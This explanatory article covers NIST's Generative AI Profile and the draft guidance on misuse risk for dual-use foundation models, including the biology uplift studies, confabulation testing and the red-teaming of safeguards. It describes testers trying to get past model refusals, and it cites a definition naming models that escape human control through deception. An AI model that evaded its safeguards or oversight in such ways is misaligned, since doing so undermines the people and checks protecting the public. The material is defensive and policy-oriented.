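# NIST's Generative AI Profile and misuse-risk guidance: from safety research to developer practice

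## What are the two NIST documents, and who are they for?

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, develops measurements and technical standards. On July 26, 2024, it released two documents on the risks of artificial intelligence. The Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1) is a finished guide for organizations that build, buy or use generative AI, which produces text, images, audio and other content. The misuse guidance (NIST AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*) was released as a draft, mainly for companies that develop the most powerful general-purpose models. It covers misuse risk, the risk that someone deliberately uses a model to cause harm, for instance to develop a biological weapon or break into computer networks.

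Both documents are voluntary. In both, NIST turned findings and methods from research on AI risk into actions an organization could take. It is hard to establish whether organizations took those actions, and whether they would have taken them anyway. Citation counts are not enough to show either.

### A standards agency and its framework

NIST cannot license an AI model, fine its developer or order it off the market. Its guidance is voluntary unless someone else makes it binding, such as a legislature, a regulator or a customer who writes it into a contract. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *NIST Issues AI Risk-Management Guidance* (2024), advised that the July 2024 documents were not legally binding but that companies departing from recommended practice could still face insurance or liability risks.

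The Generative AI Profile builds on NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed NIST to develop this framework. NIST published it after a formal request for information, three workshops and public comments on a concept paper and two drafts. The framework is meant for organizations of any size in any sector, and it divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

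For example, a hospital might consider using a program that summarizes patient records. Under *govern*, it decides who is responsible for its AI systems, what training staff need and how much risk it will accept. Under *map*, staff write down what the program is for, who will use it, whom a wrong summary could hurt and which components come from outside suppliers. They should then know enough to make an initial decision about whether to go ahead. Under *measure*, they test the program before it goes into use and regularly afterwards, for example by counting how often summaries omit an allergy. Under *manage*, they act on the results by fixing the program, restricting it or withdrawing it. Governing continues throughout the process, while the other three functions apply to particular systems. The hospital is supposed to keep repeating the process as the program and its uses change.

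NIST divides each function into categories and subcategories, which it words as outcomes. For example, one subcategory under *measure* in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) is that the organization regularly evaluates a system for safety risks and shows that the remaining risk is within a tolerance it sets itself. NIST also states that the actions are not a checklist, and organizations may pick the parts that suit their resources. Two companies can therefore follow the framework in good faith, and one may release a product that the other would have shelved. This flexibility makes the framework easy to adopt, but it also makes it hard to check a company's claim that it "follows the AI RMF".

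A *profile* applies the framework's functions, categories and subcategories to a particular setting or technology. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (July 2024) is a cross-sectoral profile, because a bank, a school and a software company may all use the same language model and run into some of the same problems.

### What the executive order asked for

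Both documents stem from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023 and which appears in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Section 4.1 gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the director of NIST, 270 days, until July 26, 2024, to produce several sets of guidelines. Section 4.1(a)(i)(A) called for a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI, which became the Generative AI Profile. Section 4.1(a)(ii) called for guidelines to help developers, especially those of dual-use foundation models, carry out red-teaming tests. These were to include guidelines on assessing and managing the safety, security and trustworthiness of dual-use foundation models, and NIST produced the misuse guidance in response.

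The two mandates partly explain why the documents look so different. The Profile had to fit the structure of NIST's existing AI Risk Management Framework, while the misuse guidance had no earlier framework to fit and its mandate started from testing.

Biden's order also attached a legal duty to the second mandate. Under section 4.2, companies developing dual-use foundation models had to report to the government how their models performed in red-team tests "based on guidance developed by NIST". Until that guidance existed, they had to report any red-team results they had on a few named dangers, including biological weapons and the discovery of software vulnerabilities. Pending a more exact rule from the Commerce Department, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data.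 NIST's voluntary guidance would have shaped these mandatory reports, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

For critical infrastructure, such as power grids, the order separated writing guidance from enforcing it even more clearly. The Department of Homeland Security was to incorporate the AI RMF into safety guidelines for owners and operators. The agencies with authority over each sector, without NIST's involvement, were then to take steps toward making those guidelines mandatory.

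### Who wrote them, and for whom

The Generative AI Profile comes from NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which also maintains the AI RMF. Eight staff members and guest researchers contributed to it, with advice from a public working group that met online. Like the AI RMF, it is for anyone who designs, develops, deploys or uses AI. That includes both a hospital that buys a chatbot and the company that trained the underlying model.

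The US AI Safety Institute (AISI), a newer body, wrote the misuse guidance. NIST's *Request for Comments on the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's Draft Document* (2024) places the institute within NIST. The government has since renamed it twice, and it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), cites a national security memorandum of October 24, 2024, as another source of authority besides the executive order. The memorandum tasked the institute with issuing guidance on testing and managing the risks of these models.

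That draft is mainly for a model's *initial developer*, the organization that first trains it. The institute reasoned that initial developers know most about a model's design and basic abilities, can reduce risks early, and control how others first get access. The draft also suggests supporting steps for cloud providers, platforms that host models, companies that build applications on someone else's model, app stores, outside evaluators, academics, government agencies and the public. A firm that builds a customer-service tool on another company's model would find most of its tasks in the Profile, and would use the misuse guidance mainly for safeguards and for monitoring how people abuse the tool.

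### Drafts and final publications

NIST issues a public draft to collect criticism and may change any part of it afterwards. The institute took comments on the first draft of the misuse guidance until September 9, 2024. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* reports that more than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society sent feedback. The institute then issued a second draft and asked for comments again. The Generative AI Profile is a final publication, which means that NIST has approved the text and stands behind it. The agency's Editorial Review Board approved it on July 25, 2024, a day before its release.

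Final does not mean permanent. NIST calls the AI RMF a living document and is now revising it.

| Document | Date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI RMF 1.0 (NIST AI 100-1) | January 2023 | Final; revision in progress |
| Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1) | July 26, 2024 | Final |
| Misuse guidance (NIST AI 800-1), initial public draft | July 26, 2024 | Replaced by the second draft |
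| Misuse guidance (NIST AI 800-1), second public draft | January 15, 2025 | Comments closed March 15, 2025; no final version |

In early December 2026, NIST's online list of AI news showed newer drafts and reports but no final version of the misuse guidance. Neither document is binding, so developers can follow a draft as freely as a final text. Draft status matters more to people who want to cite a document in a law or contract, because they need wording that won't change. NIST treats drafts as provisional. In a standard note in its cybersecurity drafts, it tells readers that existing requirements and guidelines remain in effect until it completes the new publication, though federal agencies may wish to follow the drafts for planning.

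NIST still uses the same procedure. On November 24, 2026, it opened a comment period of about three months on an initial public draft about measuring how much a model helps people with a task, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, the term federal agencies now use instead of "artificial intelligence" because Executive Order 14434 directs them to. Only the term has changed. *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a notice from the National Institutes of Health, defines SI in the words of the existing statutory definition of AI.

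### The basic terms

A **foundation model** is a large model that a developer trains on broad data and that people can use for many purposes. The models behind general chatbots are a familiar example.

A **dual-use foundation model** is a foundation model that performs very well at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, or that could easily be modified to do so. Executive Order 14110, which sets out this definition, also requires the model to have at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The order's three examples of such tasks are making it much easier for non-experts to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws for powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. The second draft of the misuse guidance quotes the full definition,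 including the example of escaping human control, but its subject is the harm that people deliberately do with a model. A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards, so the definition depends on what the model could do rather than how it behaves for an ordinary user. Readers of the Generative AI Profile can easily miss the part about danger, because a footnote there quotes the definition only as far as the breadth of a model's uses. Under that shortened version, almost any large language model would seem to qualify.

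A **capability evaluation** is a test of what a model can do, often on tasks related to a particular harm. An evaluator might ask a model questions about laboratory procedures or have it try to break into a simulated network.

**Red-teaming** is testing in which people try to make a system fail or defeat its safeguards. The two kinds of test measure different things, since a model may contain dangerous information and still refuse every request for it. The order doesn't separate them clearly, because its definition of red-teaming covers the search for flaws, unwanted behavior and misuse risks in general. Its reporting duty also relies on red-team tests to assess whether a model lowers the barrier to biological weapons, which is a question about capability. This broad use of the term helps explain how a mandate about red-teaming could lead to guidance on managing misuse risk as a whole.

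A **frontier safety framework** is a developer's published policy on how it will test its most capable models and what it will do when they become dangerous. A **system card** is the report a developer publishes with a particular model, describing its abilities, the tests it went through and its safeguards. These documents are the main places where people outside the company can look for signs of NIST's guidance.

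### Four levels of uptake

Such traces vary a great deal in what they prove. They fall into four levels, which an imaginary developer called Northfield can illustrate.

1. **Mention.** Northfield lists the misuse guidance among the references in its system card.
2. **Claimed alignment.** Northfield writes in its frontier safety framework that its practices are "consistent with NIST guidance", without naming a practice.
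3. **Traceable adoption of a method.** Northfield starts running a test it had not run before, describes it in enough detail to match it to the guidance, and credits the guidance as the source.
4. **Changed decision.** The new test exposes a weak safeguard, and Northfield postpones the release of its model for two months to repair it.

Evidence that the guidance changed what anyone did appears only at the third level, and evidence that the change affected a model appears only at the fourth. A mention takes one sentence to write. Claiming alignment takes little more effort when the guidance is as flexible as the AI RMF, and the claim can be accurate even if the guidance changed nothing, because the company may have worked the same way for years before NIST wrote it.

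*A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026), a report for NIST by Julia Lane of New York University, defines the impact of a standard as the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it. Comparing before and after does not measure that difference, because other things change in the meantime. For example, the number of American developers who test their safeguards might rise from four in ten before the guidance appeared to eight in ten a year later. If the number rose from four to seven over the same year among ten similar developers who had never seen the guidance, the guidance would account for only one of the four additional developers.

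Such a comparison group is hard to find here because anyone can read the misuse guidance for free and only a few companies build the kind of models it covers. Lane adds that firms adopting a voluntary standard may already have been more careful than others, and that AI products often draw on several standards at once, which makes it hard to attribute results to any one of them. Lane is writing about formal standards, which recognized standards bodies produce by consensus, but the reasoning applies equally to guidance from a government agency. Lane also found very little research on whether standards of any kind achieve their goals.

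Dates and details can still narrow the question. If a developer publicly described a test in 2023, it cannot have learned the test from a document released in July 2024. If it adopted an unusual procedure soon after the guidance recommended it, and cited the guidance as its reason, influence is the more likely explanation. Lane lists incorporation into regulation among the proposed ways to track whether a standard is in use. A law or contract that names a NIST document does show that the document has acquired legal weight, but only a developer's own conduct can show whether it then tests a model differently.

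## What does the Generative AI Profile recommend, and on what evidence?

The Generative AI Profile lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, followed by tables of suggested actions that fill more than half of its 60 pages. NIST included only risks for which it saw empirical evidence at the time and left out "speculative risks" from more advanced future systems.

| Risk | What it covers |
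|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge or design abilities relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons |
| Confabulation | False content that a model states with confidence, commonly called hallucination |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Easier production of threats, incitement and hate speech, or advice on self-harm and crime |
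| Data privacy | Leaks and unauthorized use of personal data |
| Environmental impacts | Effects of the computing power that models consume |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Discrimination, worse performance for some groups, overly uniform output |
| Human-AI configuration | Over-reliance on a system, unwarranted aversion to it, or emotional attachment |
| Information integrity | Misinformation and disinformation on a large scale |
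| Information security | Easier hacking, and attacks on AI systems themselves |
| Intellectual property | Unauthorized copying of protected works, exposure of trade secrets |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Includes synthetic child sexual abuse material and intimate images without consent |
| Value chain and component integration | Poorly vetted data, models or software from outside suppliers |

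NIST does not rank the twelve risks. In a footnote, it offers one way to group them: malfunctions, misuse by people, and effects on society. Some risks fit more than one group, and data privacy appears in all three.

### How the actions work

Every suggested action has a code. In GV-1.3-003, for example, GV stands for the *govern* function of the AI RMF, 1.3 is the subcategory on how much risk management a system needs, and 003 is the third action under it. The action is to draw up a test plan and a response policy before developing highly capable models, and to check periodically for dangerous abilities related to CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. NIST tags it with two of the twelve risks, CBRN information or capabilities and information security. NIST also lists the kinds of work each subcategory concerns, such as AI deployment or procurement, because an action for the company that trained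 a model may be irrelevant to a hospital that uses it.

The tables contain 212 actions in 49 subcategories. The last two columns show how many actions are tagged with each of the two risks this section examines in detail.

| Function | Subcategories | Actions | Tagged CBRN | Tagged confabulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 15 | 58 | 13 | 3 |
| Map | 9 | 39 | 4 | 0 |
| Measure | 16 | 72 | 9 | 10 |
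| Manage | 9 | 43 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 49 | 212 | 31 | 18 |

The actions vary so much in scope that their number, whether in the Profile or in a company's report, is a poor guide to the work involved. GV-4.2-001 covers only establishing terms of use and terms of service, while MS-2.11-002 includes field tests with different groups of people, red-teaming for bias, several statistical measures of fairness, and hand-labeling a sample of live output.

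### The working group and the draft

The public working group that advised NIST strongly influenced the choice of actions. NIST limited the group to four subjects, which it calls primary considerations, and wrote the actions mainly for those. It gave no actions for AI RMF subcategories outside those subjects, but said it might add some later.

The first consideration, governance, covers who in an organization makes decisions about AI and how it vets suppliers. NIST mostly suggests reusing controls that organizations already have, such as audits, staff education and purchasing checks. Content provenance means tracking where text, images or data came from, for instance with a watermark in an AI-generated photograph. Pre-deployment testing is done before release, and incident disclosure means reporting harm that an AI system contributed to. NIST noted that there were no formal channels for such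 reports, and that public databases decided case by case what to record, some of them based on the amount of media coverage.

Provenance had the clearest influence on the Profile's tables of recommended actions. About a third of the actions are tagged for information integrity, and many of these concern watermarks, metadata and other ways of tracing content. Only four are tagged for environmental impacts. This difference probably reflects what NIST asked the working group to discuss, since NIST does not report finding that one harm is worse than the other.

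NIST took comments on a draft from April 29 to June 2, 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*. NIST's public list of commenters includes the American Bankers Association, Amazon, and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization. Like the final version, the draft had twelve risks, but it had more than 400 possible actions, as the law firm Hogan Lovells reported in *Mitigating Generative AI Risks*. NIST approved the final version, which has about half as many actions, less than two months after comments closed.

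NIST also changed some of the categories between the draft and the final version. BABL AI's *NIST Releases Groundbreaking Framework for Managing Risks in Generative AI* gives the draft's names, which included "dangerous or violent recommendations" and "toxicity, bias, and homogenization". The final version groups hateful content with dangerous and violent content, and puts bias in a category without toxicity. NIST also broadened the weapons category, which is called "CBRN Information" in Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NIST AI 6001 RFC* (2024), a comment on the draft. The final version adds "or Capabilities" to the name and design abilities to the definition, so the category now clearly covers models that help design something dangerous as well as those that repeat or explain published facts.

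The final text has some inconsistencies. One action is tagged "Civil Rights violations", which is not one of the twelve risks. NIST also refers readers to tables in Appendix B, which contains only references.

### Biological weapons: two studies from 2024

In its discussion of CBRN weapons, NIST wrote that recent research had found that language models gave "minimal assistance beyond traditional search engine queries" in creating biological threats and planning attacks. NIST took this to suggest that the best models at the time did not substantially increase the operational likelihood of an attack. The passage links to two January 2024 experiments that compared people who had a language model with people who had only the internet.

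In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a study for the research organization RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had teams of researchers play attackers and write plans. The main comparison involved twelve teams of three people, with three teams for each of four fictional scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had a language model, each a different one. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could work at most 80 hours. Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, then scored the plans from 1 to 9 for biological and operational feasibility. Mouton, Lucas and Guest combined the two scores as a geometric mean (the square root of their product), so a plan with a 9 and a 1 would get a 3 rather than the 5 that an ordinary average would give.

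Plans from teams with a model averaged 3.30 and plans from teams without one averaged 3.52, a difference that could easily arise by chance (p = 0.64). None of the plans was good enough to be the basis for an effective attack.

The study compared eight teams that had a model with four that did not, and Mouton and colleagues concluded that who was in a team probably mattered more than whether it had a model. They also ran three teams with different backgrounds. One of these, whose members were skilled at getting around a model's safeguards, had the best score of all 15, but from its chat logs and interviews, the score appeared to come from careful reading of published papers. Its plan also did not go through the formal scoring discussion, a step that lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average. One of the two models refused many detailed questions, and its teams went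 back to searching the web, so the result for that model reflects its safeguards as well as its knowledge.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an experiment with individuals instead of teams. The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half of each group could also use GPT-4. The experts in that half had a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Participants completed five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, in supervised sessions of up to five hours. Expert graders scored the answers out of 10 without knowing which came from people with GPT-4. Average accuracy scores were 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 for experts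 and 0.25 points higher for students. Average completeness scores were 0.82 and 0.41 points higher. None of these differences was statistically significant.

OpenAI acknowledged that its study of 100 people could have detected only very large effects. The company called the uplift mild and inconclusive, and thought the version without refusals might help experts find information. "Minimal assistance" is a fair summary of RAND's result but somewhat understates OpenAI's. Both experiments ended with written answers, so neither could show whether anyone would have succeeded in a laboratory, which matters for a conclusion about the likelihood of an attack. Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, four months before NIST finished the Profile, that nobody should treat the studies' findings as conclusive, given their limitations.

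NIST limited the claim in its summary to models available when the studies took place, suggested continued monitoring, and pointed out that making a weapon takes expertise, materials and infrastructure as well as information.

### What later studies found

Newer models soon did much better on written biology tests. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, as a biosecurity researcher recalled in a post for the evaluation organization METR (2026). That June, OpenAI said it expected upcoming models to reach the "high" level of biological risk in its safety policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). OpenAI argued in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* against waiting for a biological threat event before deciding how strong its safeguards should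 be.

A model's test scores do not show whether a beginner can use its knowledge. Two groups of researchers published experiments on this in February 2026. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer. They had far more time than OpenAI's participants had in 2024, up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Despite the models' safeguards, novices with language models did better than those with only the internet, and also outperformed experts.

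In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested 153 people with very little laboratory experience in a physical laboratory. Participants had eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to work on a series of tasks that together modeled the production of a virus. Half had only the internet, while the other half could also use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Four people in the group with models (5.2 percent) completed the whole workflow, compared with five in the internet-only group (6.6 percent; p = 0.759).

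So few people finished that this measure was unlikely to detect a moderate effect. On the smaller steps, the group with models did better in 16 of 17 cases, according to *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, which ran the trial. Active Site called this a positive trend that was not statistically significant. In *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a University of Virginia commentator considered the two February studies the most rigorous attempts so far to assess these risks empirically.

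The studies' results differ because they measured different things. NIST's 2024 summary is out of date on finding and using information at a computer. It has held up better on laboratory bench work, since the trial by Hong and colleagues found no clear advantage for beginners. But the models in that trial are now more than a year old, and neither study tested how much a model helps experts, who had the larger gains in OpenAI's 2024 study.

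### From the evidence to the actions

Although NIST read the evidence as reassuring, it tagged 31 actions with the CBRN risk. These include having a plan to halt the development or deployment of a system that poses an unacceptable risk (GV-1.3-007), involving national security professionals (GV-2.1-004), and protecting whistleblowers (GV-2.1-005). NIST also suggests that developers look for CBRN information in training data and remove it where appropriate (MG-3.1-004). It recommends evaluating both what a model can do and how robust its safeguards are (GV-1.2-002), checking how the system handles malicious requests (MS-2.6-006), and regularly testing whether people can get around its safety measures (MS-2.6-007).

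NIST does not specify the tasks for any of these tests or what result should worry a developer. None of the profile's actions covers the kind of experiment that produced its evidence, which compares people with and without the model. In 2024, a developer had to learn how to run one from the RAND and OpenAI reports, because NIST did not publish its own draft on measuring how much a model helps people until November 2026.

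### Could a tester measure confabulation from the text?

Confabulation is a more everyday problem. NIST explains that language models predict the next word from patterns in their training data, which can produce false statements as well as true ones. In one of its examples, a false summary of a patient's records leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. This is the main danger with the hospital program described earlier.

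Suppose a tester at that hospital collects the ten *measure* actions with the confabulation tag. She learns that she should:

- check the sources and citations in the program's output, both before release and afterwards (MS-2.5-003);
- use "empirically validated methods" to evaluate claims about what the model can do (MS-2.3-002);
- avoid drawing general conclusions from anecdotes (MS-2.5-001);
- observe the program under real working conditions (MS-4.2-002);
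- find out whether each metric really captures what it should, and estimate its bias and variance (MS-2.13-001).

This is sound advice, but it's too general for her to run a test with. She doesn't know how many summaries to check, whether leaving out an allergy counts as a confabulation or only inventing one does, or who decides when two doctors disagree about what a record means. Sample size alone could change her conclusion. If she checks 100 summaries and finds no invented diagnosis, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. In GV-1.3-002, NIST suggests setting minimum thresholds before approving a system for release, but it gives no figures.

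The action closest to an actual test for confabulation is MP-2.3-001, under which a tester compares a system's output with known correct answers. NIST tagged it only with information integrity, so a search for the confabulation tag would miss it. The reference list includes work that would help a tester, such as a 2024 paper by Wei and colleagues on the factual accuracy of long answers and one by Wu and colleagues on how well models cite medical references, but none of the confabulation actions mentions either paper.

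NIST is more specific about bias. In MS-2.11-001, it names test sets including Winogender Schemas, which pairs sentences that differ only in the gender of a pronoun. A tester could run that set but would still have to decide what score is acceptable. For several other risks, including confabulation, NIST names its own testing environment, Dioptra (MS-2.3-004), but doesn't say which tests to run in it.

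The Profile's text alone is therefore enough to draft a test plan for confabulation but not to carry it out. Patrick Hall, who contributed to the Profile, evidently saw room for a more technical companion. He maintains a separate collection of material for writing technical standards and procedures, listed in Ecosyste.ms' *Generative AI Risk Management Resources*. The collection follows the April draft of the Profile and, according to its introduction, should be combined with a higher-level governance approach such as the AI RMF.

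### Red-teaming, field testing and public feedback

Appendix A, where NIST discusses the four considerations, covers method in more detail. NIST acknowledges there that current pre-deployment testing has weaknesses, since a model that does well on an exam written for humans is not necessarily reliable in that field, and laboratory results may not carry over to real conditions. The biology studies later supported this, finding that models that beat experts on written questions gave beginners no clear advantage in completing laboratory work.

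NIST then discusses three ways of getting "structured public feedback", and it describes red-teaming most fully. It distinguishes teams of ordinary users, teams of specialists, mixed teams, and teams in which people work with an AI system. Ordinary users are more effective in large groups, for example, and specialists can check or improve the prompts that ordinary users write. NIST also wants red-teamers to know the field in which people will use the system, and it recommends further analysis of their results before anyone bases a decision on them. It does not cover how long to continue, how to score what the team finds, or how to compare one exercise with the next. Its reference list includes a 2024 paper by Feffer and colleagues with the title *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?*

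NIST says less about field testing. It explains that these tests simulate the conditions in which people will use a system, and that tests with large groups can provide estimates of how likely a harm is. NIST includes randomized experiments in its definition but gives no guidance on control groups or numbers of participants. Under the third approach, participatory engagement, it spends about a sentence each on focus groups, small user studies and surveys. NIST stresses informed consent and compensation for participants in all of this work.

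NIST's action tables name many other methods without explaining them, including "chaos testing", "gradient-based attributions", "membership inference" and "equalized odds". A specialist will recognize the terms from her own field and look up the rest, but a hospital administrator could make little use of them.

### The price of breadth

The Profile covers twelve risks in the same format, including biological weapons, copyright and carbon emissions, and there were later calls to remove some of them. It gives small organizations little help in deciding what to do first. NIST suggests allocating resources by the severity and likelihood of harm, but an organization without experts may be unable to judge either. The wording is also general, as in the AI RMF itself, which makes compliance hard to check.

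Still, there is a good case for a flexible document. *NIST releases its Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), by the law firm DLA Piper, describes the Profile as sector-agnostic, and a detailed test for medical summaries would be no use to a bank. Specific content also ages quickly. The Profile's summary of the biological evidence was among its most concrete passages, and new results made part of it outdated within two years, while the advice to keep testing remained current. Mouton and colleagues resisted standard procedures in red-teaming because they feared that testers who all followed one script would protect systems against a limited set of threats and miss the ones that nobody had predicted.

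These arguments justify NIST leaving the choice of scenarios, test sets and thresholds to the organization, but they don't justify giving so little guidance on how to report a test. NIST could have asked every tester to record how many people or outputs a test covered, what the comparison was, and how the scoring worked. RAND and OpenAI published these details, which is why Walsh and others could find the weak points in their studies. In one action, MS-2.8-002, NIST does suggest documenting the instructions that red-teamers receive.

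## What does the misuse guidance ask a developer to do?

The U.S. AI Safety Institute asked for much fuller records in the misuse guidance than NIST did in the Generative AI Profile. The second draft of the guidance, from January 2025, lists suggested records for every practice. For example, a developer that runs a red-teaming exercise would record which risk the exercise addressed, the team's goal and members, and how much time and model access the team had. The developer would also describe each capability evaluation in enough detail for someone else to repeat it.

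The main text has four layers. Its seven *objectives* are outcomes to aim for, such as measuring misuse risk. Its 20 *practices* are ways to achieve those objectives, such as red-teaming a model's safeguards. Its 94 *recommendations* describe what often makes a practice effective, such as giving the red team a clearly defined task. *Documentation* is the record that could show whether the developer carried out a practice and how well it worked.

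NIST wants developers to aim for all seven objectives, but it offers the practices only as examples. A developer may use a different method, in which case NIST suggests keeping similar records and explaining why the method works at least as well. The objectives are ordered by the stages of a model's life, from planning to use, although planning, protection and disclosure can continue throughout.

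### Before training: identify, plan and protect

Work on the first objective, identifying misuse risk, starts before the model exists, so the developer studies *proxy models*, which are models already in use that may have similar abilities. It gathers evidence on how useful they are for potentially harmful tasks, how often people misuse them and how well their safeguards work. It then forecasts how the planned model will differ and estimates how uncertain that forecast is. This method suits a developer that is catching up with its rivals better than one in the lead, whose next model may have no close equivalent in use.

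The developer then writes *threat profiles*. Each one describes who might misuse the model, the steps they would have to complete, which of those steps the model would help with, and what harm would follow. One ability may need several profiles, because a criminal group and a foreign government would make different use of a model's ability to find software flaws.

This example of the procedure uses Northfield, the imaginary developer from earlier, and invented numbers. One of Northfield's threat profiles describes a fraud ring that wants to trick a large company into paying false invoices. The ring has to research the company, imitate one of its suppliers and move the money before anyone notices. Northfield's planned model could help with the research and the imitation. A successful fraud would cost the company $50 million.

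For each profile, the developer estimates how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the AI RMF, defines risk as a combination of the two. For a single large event, they are usually multiplied. Suppose the ring has a 2 percent chance of success each year with existing tools. The expected loss is 2 percent of $50 million, or $1 million a year. With Northfield's model and no safeguards, the chance rises to 3 percent and the expected loss to $1.5 million. The marginal risk is the difference, $0.5 million a year.

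The institute applies the guidance only to marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what people could already do without it. NIST emphasized this when it announced the second draft. The first $1 million in damage therefore isn't part of the marginal risk from Northfield's model, since the ring could cause that much without it.

This makes the choice of baseline very important. Existing tools include other AI models, so if a competitor already sells a model that raises the chance to 3 percent, an equally capable model from Northfield may have a marginal risk of zero. Successive developers could also each add a little to the existing risk, so that the total keeps growing even though no single addition looks large. The institute recommends updating estimates when the world becomes more or less vulnerable, but it doesn't ask anyone to add up the contributions of successive models.

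Multiplying probability by damage is less practical for crimes that happen thousands of times a year. For these, the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests starting with the damage a type of cyberattack already does and estimating how much a model would increase it. In its example, a model automates a task that takes up 20 percent of an attacker's time. Each attack then takes 80 percent as long, so the attacker can attempt 25 percent more of them, and the marginal risk is a quarter of the existing damage. The institute warns that the real effect is unlikely to be so simple. For example, each additional target may be harder to break into than the last, or attacks that take less work may attract more attackers.

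Under the guidance, the developer keeps a record of its proxy models, its threat profiles, why it thinks those profiles cover enough, how it plans to update them, and a risk assessment for each. Where it can, it also compares its past predictions with what proxy models did in the world. That comparison could be the most useful record because it would show whether the developer's forecasts deserve trust.

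The second objective is to *plan*. The developer uses its forecasts and risk assessments to choose safeguards for each worrying ability. It weighs their benefits and drawbacks, and works out what security, research, testing and time it will need. Northfield might plan to train its model to refuse requests to impersonate real suppliers, and to watch for accounts that keep making them. The developer records how it chose the safeguards, why it expects them to be adequate, and what concrete steps it will take if later tests suggest that they aren't. It helps to decide on those steps early, because it will be harder to think clearly about them a week before a planned release.

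The third objective is to *protect* the model from theft, "if necessary". The developer goes back to its threat profiles and asks whether someone who stole the model could do more harm. A filter on Northfield's website would not stop a thief who had a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. The institute covers misuse by customers with legitimate access under other objectives.

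The institute recommends that developers consider theft by insiders as well as outside hackers, and that they limit who in the company can access the weights or require two people to act together. One of its firmest recommendations is that a developer should build a model whose safety depends on secrecy only when it has sufficiently reduced the risk of theft, and should adjust or halt development if it learns the risk has increased. The developer should also record its evidence about the risk and the security measures it took.

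### Before release: measure and mitigate

By the fourth objective, the developer has a list of worrying abilities and a model to test for them. The institute recommends testing during training, after training, and once the model is part of a product. A developer can begin with automated tests that need few resources and move to more demanding ones if the results are worrying or unclear.

Simple tests are better at ruling out a danger than at confirming it. If Northfield's model can't write a believable message from a supplier, it probably can't help much with the whole fraud. If it can, Northfield still doesn't know whether the ring would succeed more often, and needs a more realistic test. An appendix describes tests ranging from written questions to physical experiments. They include uplift studies, which compare people with and without a model and which NIST covers in its November 2026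 draft.

Evaluators are supposed to get the best performance they can from the model by improving prompts, adding software tools or training it further. Without this work, known as elicitation, a model could seem harmless only because it was tested poorly. If real attackers could put in more effort than the evaluators did, the developer should allow for that when interpreting the results. The developer should also check whether test questions appeared in the training data, since the model may have learned the answers.

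The second practice under this objective is to red-team the safeguards. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends choosing team members for their ability and their independence from the developer, and giving them a clear goal, a measure of success and an incentive to succeed. They should know at least as much about the model as an attacker would. Because an attacker may still have more time, the developer can make the team's task easier, for example by splitting it into parts or giving the team more access.

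Red-teamers often can't attempt the real crime and have to work on a substitute. Northfield's team might try to get the model to imitate an invented supplier and deceive volunteers. The substitute should be at least as easy as the real task, including any difficulty the safeguards add. Otherwise the team could fail at the substitute even though a real fraud ring would succeed at the crime.

The developer records the tests it used for each threat profile, the results, a sample of the data, and what it thinks the results imply about misuse. For red-teaming, it adds a summary of how far the team got and how the team interpreted the outcome.

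The fifth objective is to *mitigate* risk before release. The developer uses these results to put safeguards in place and decide whether and how to release the model. The institute lists several kinds of safeguards in an appendix. A developer can remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, block suspicious use, restrict access, or release the model in stages. It can also work with others on protections outside the model, such as fixing weaknesses in computer systems. If no practical combination is enough, the institute suggests that delaying development may be appropriate. Before relying on any safeguard, the developer should have evidence that it works.

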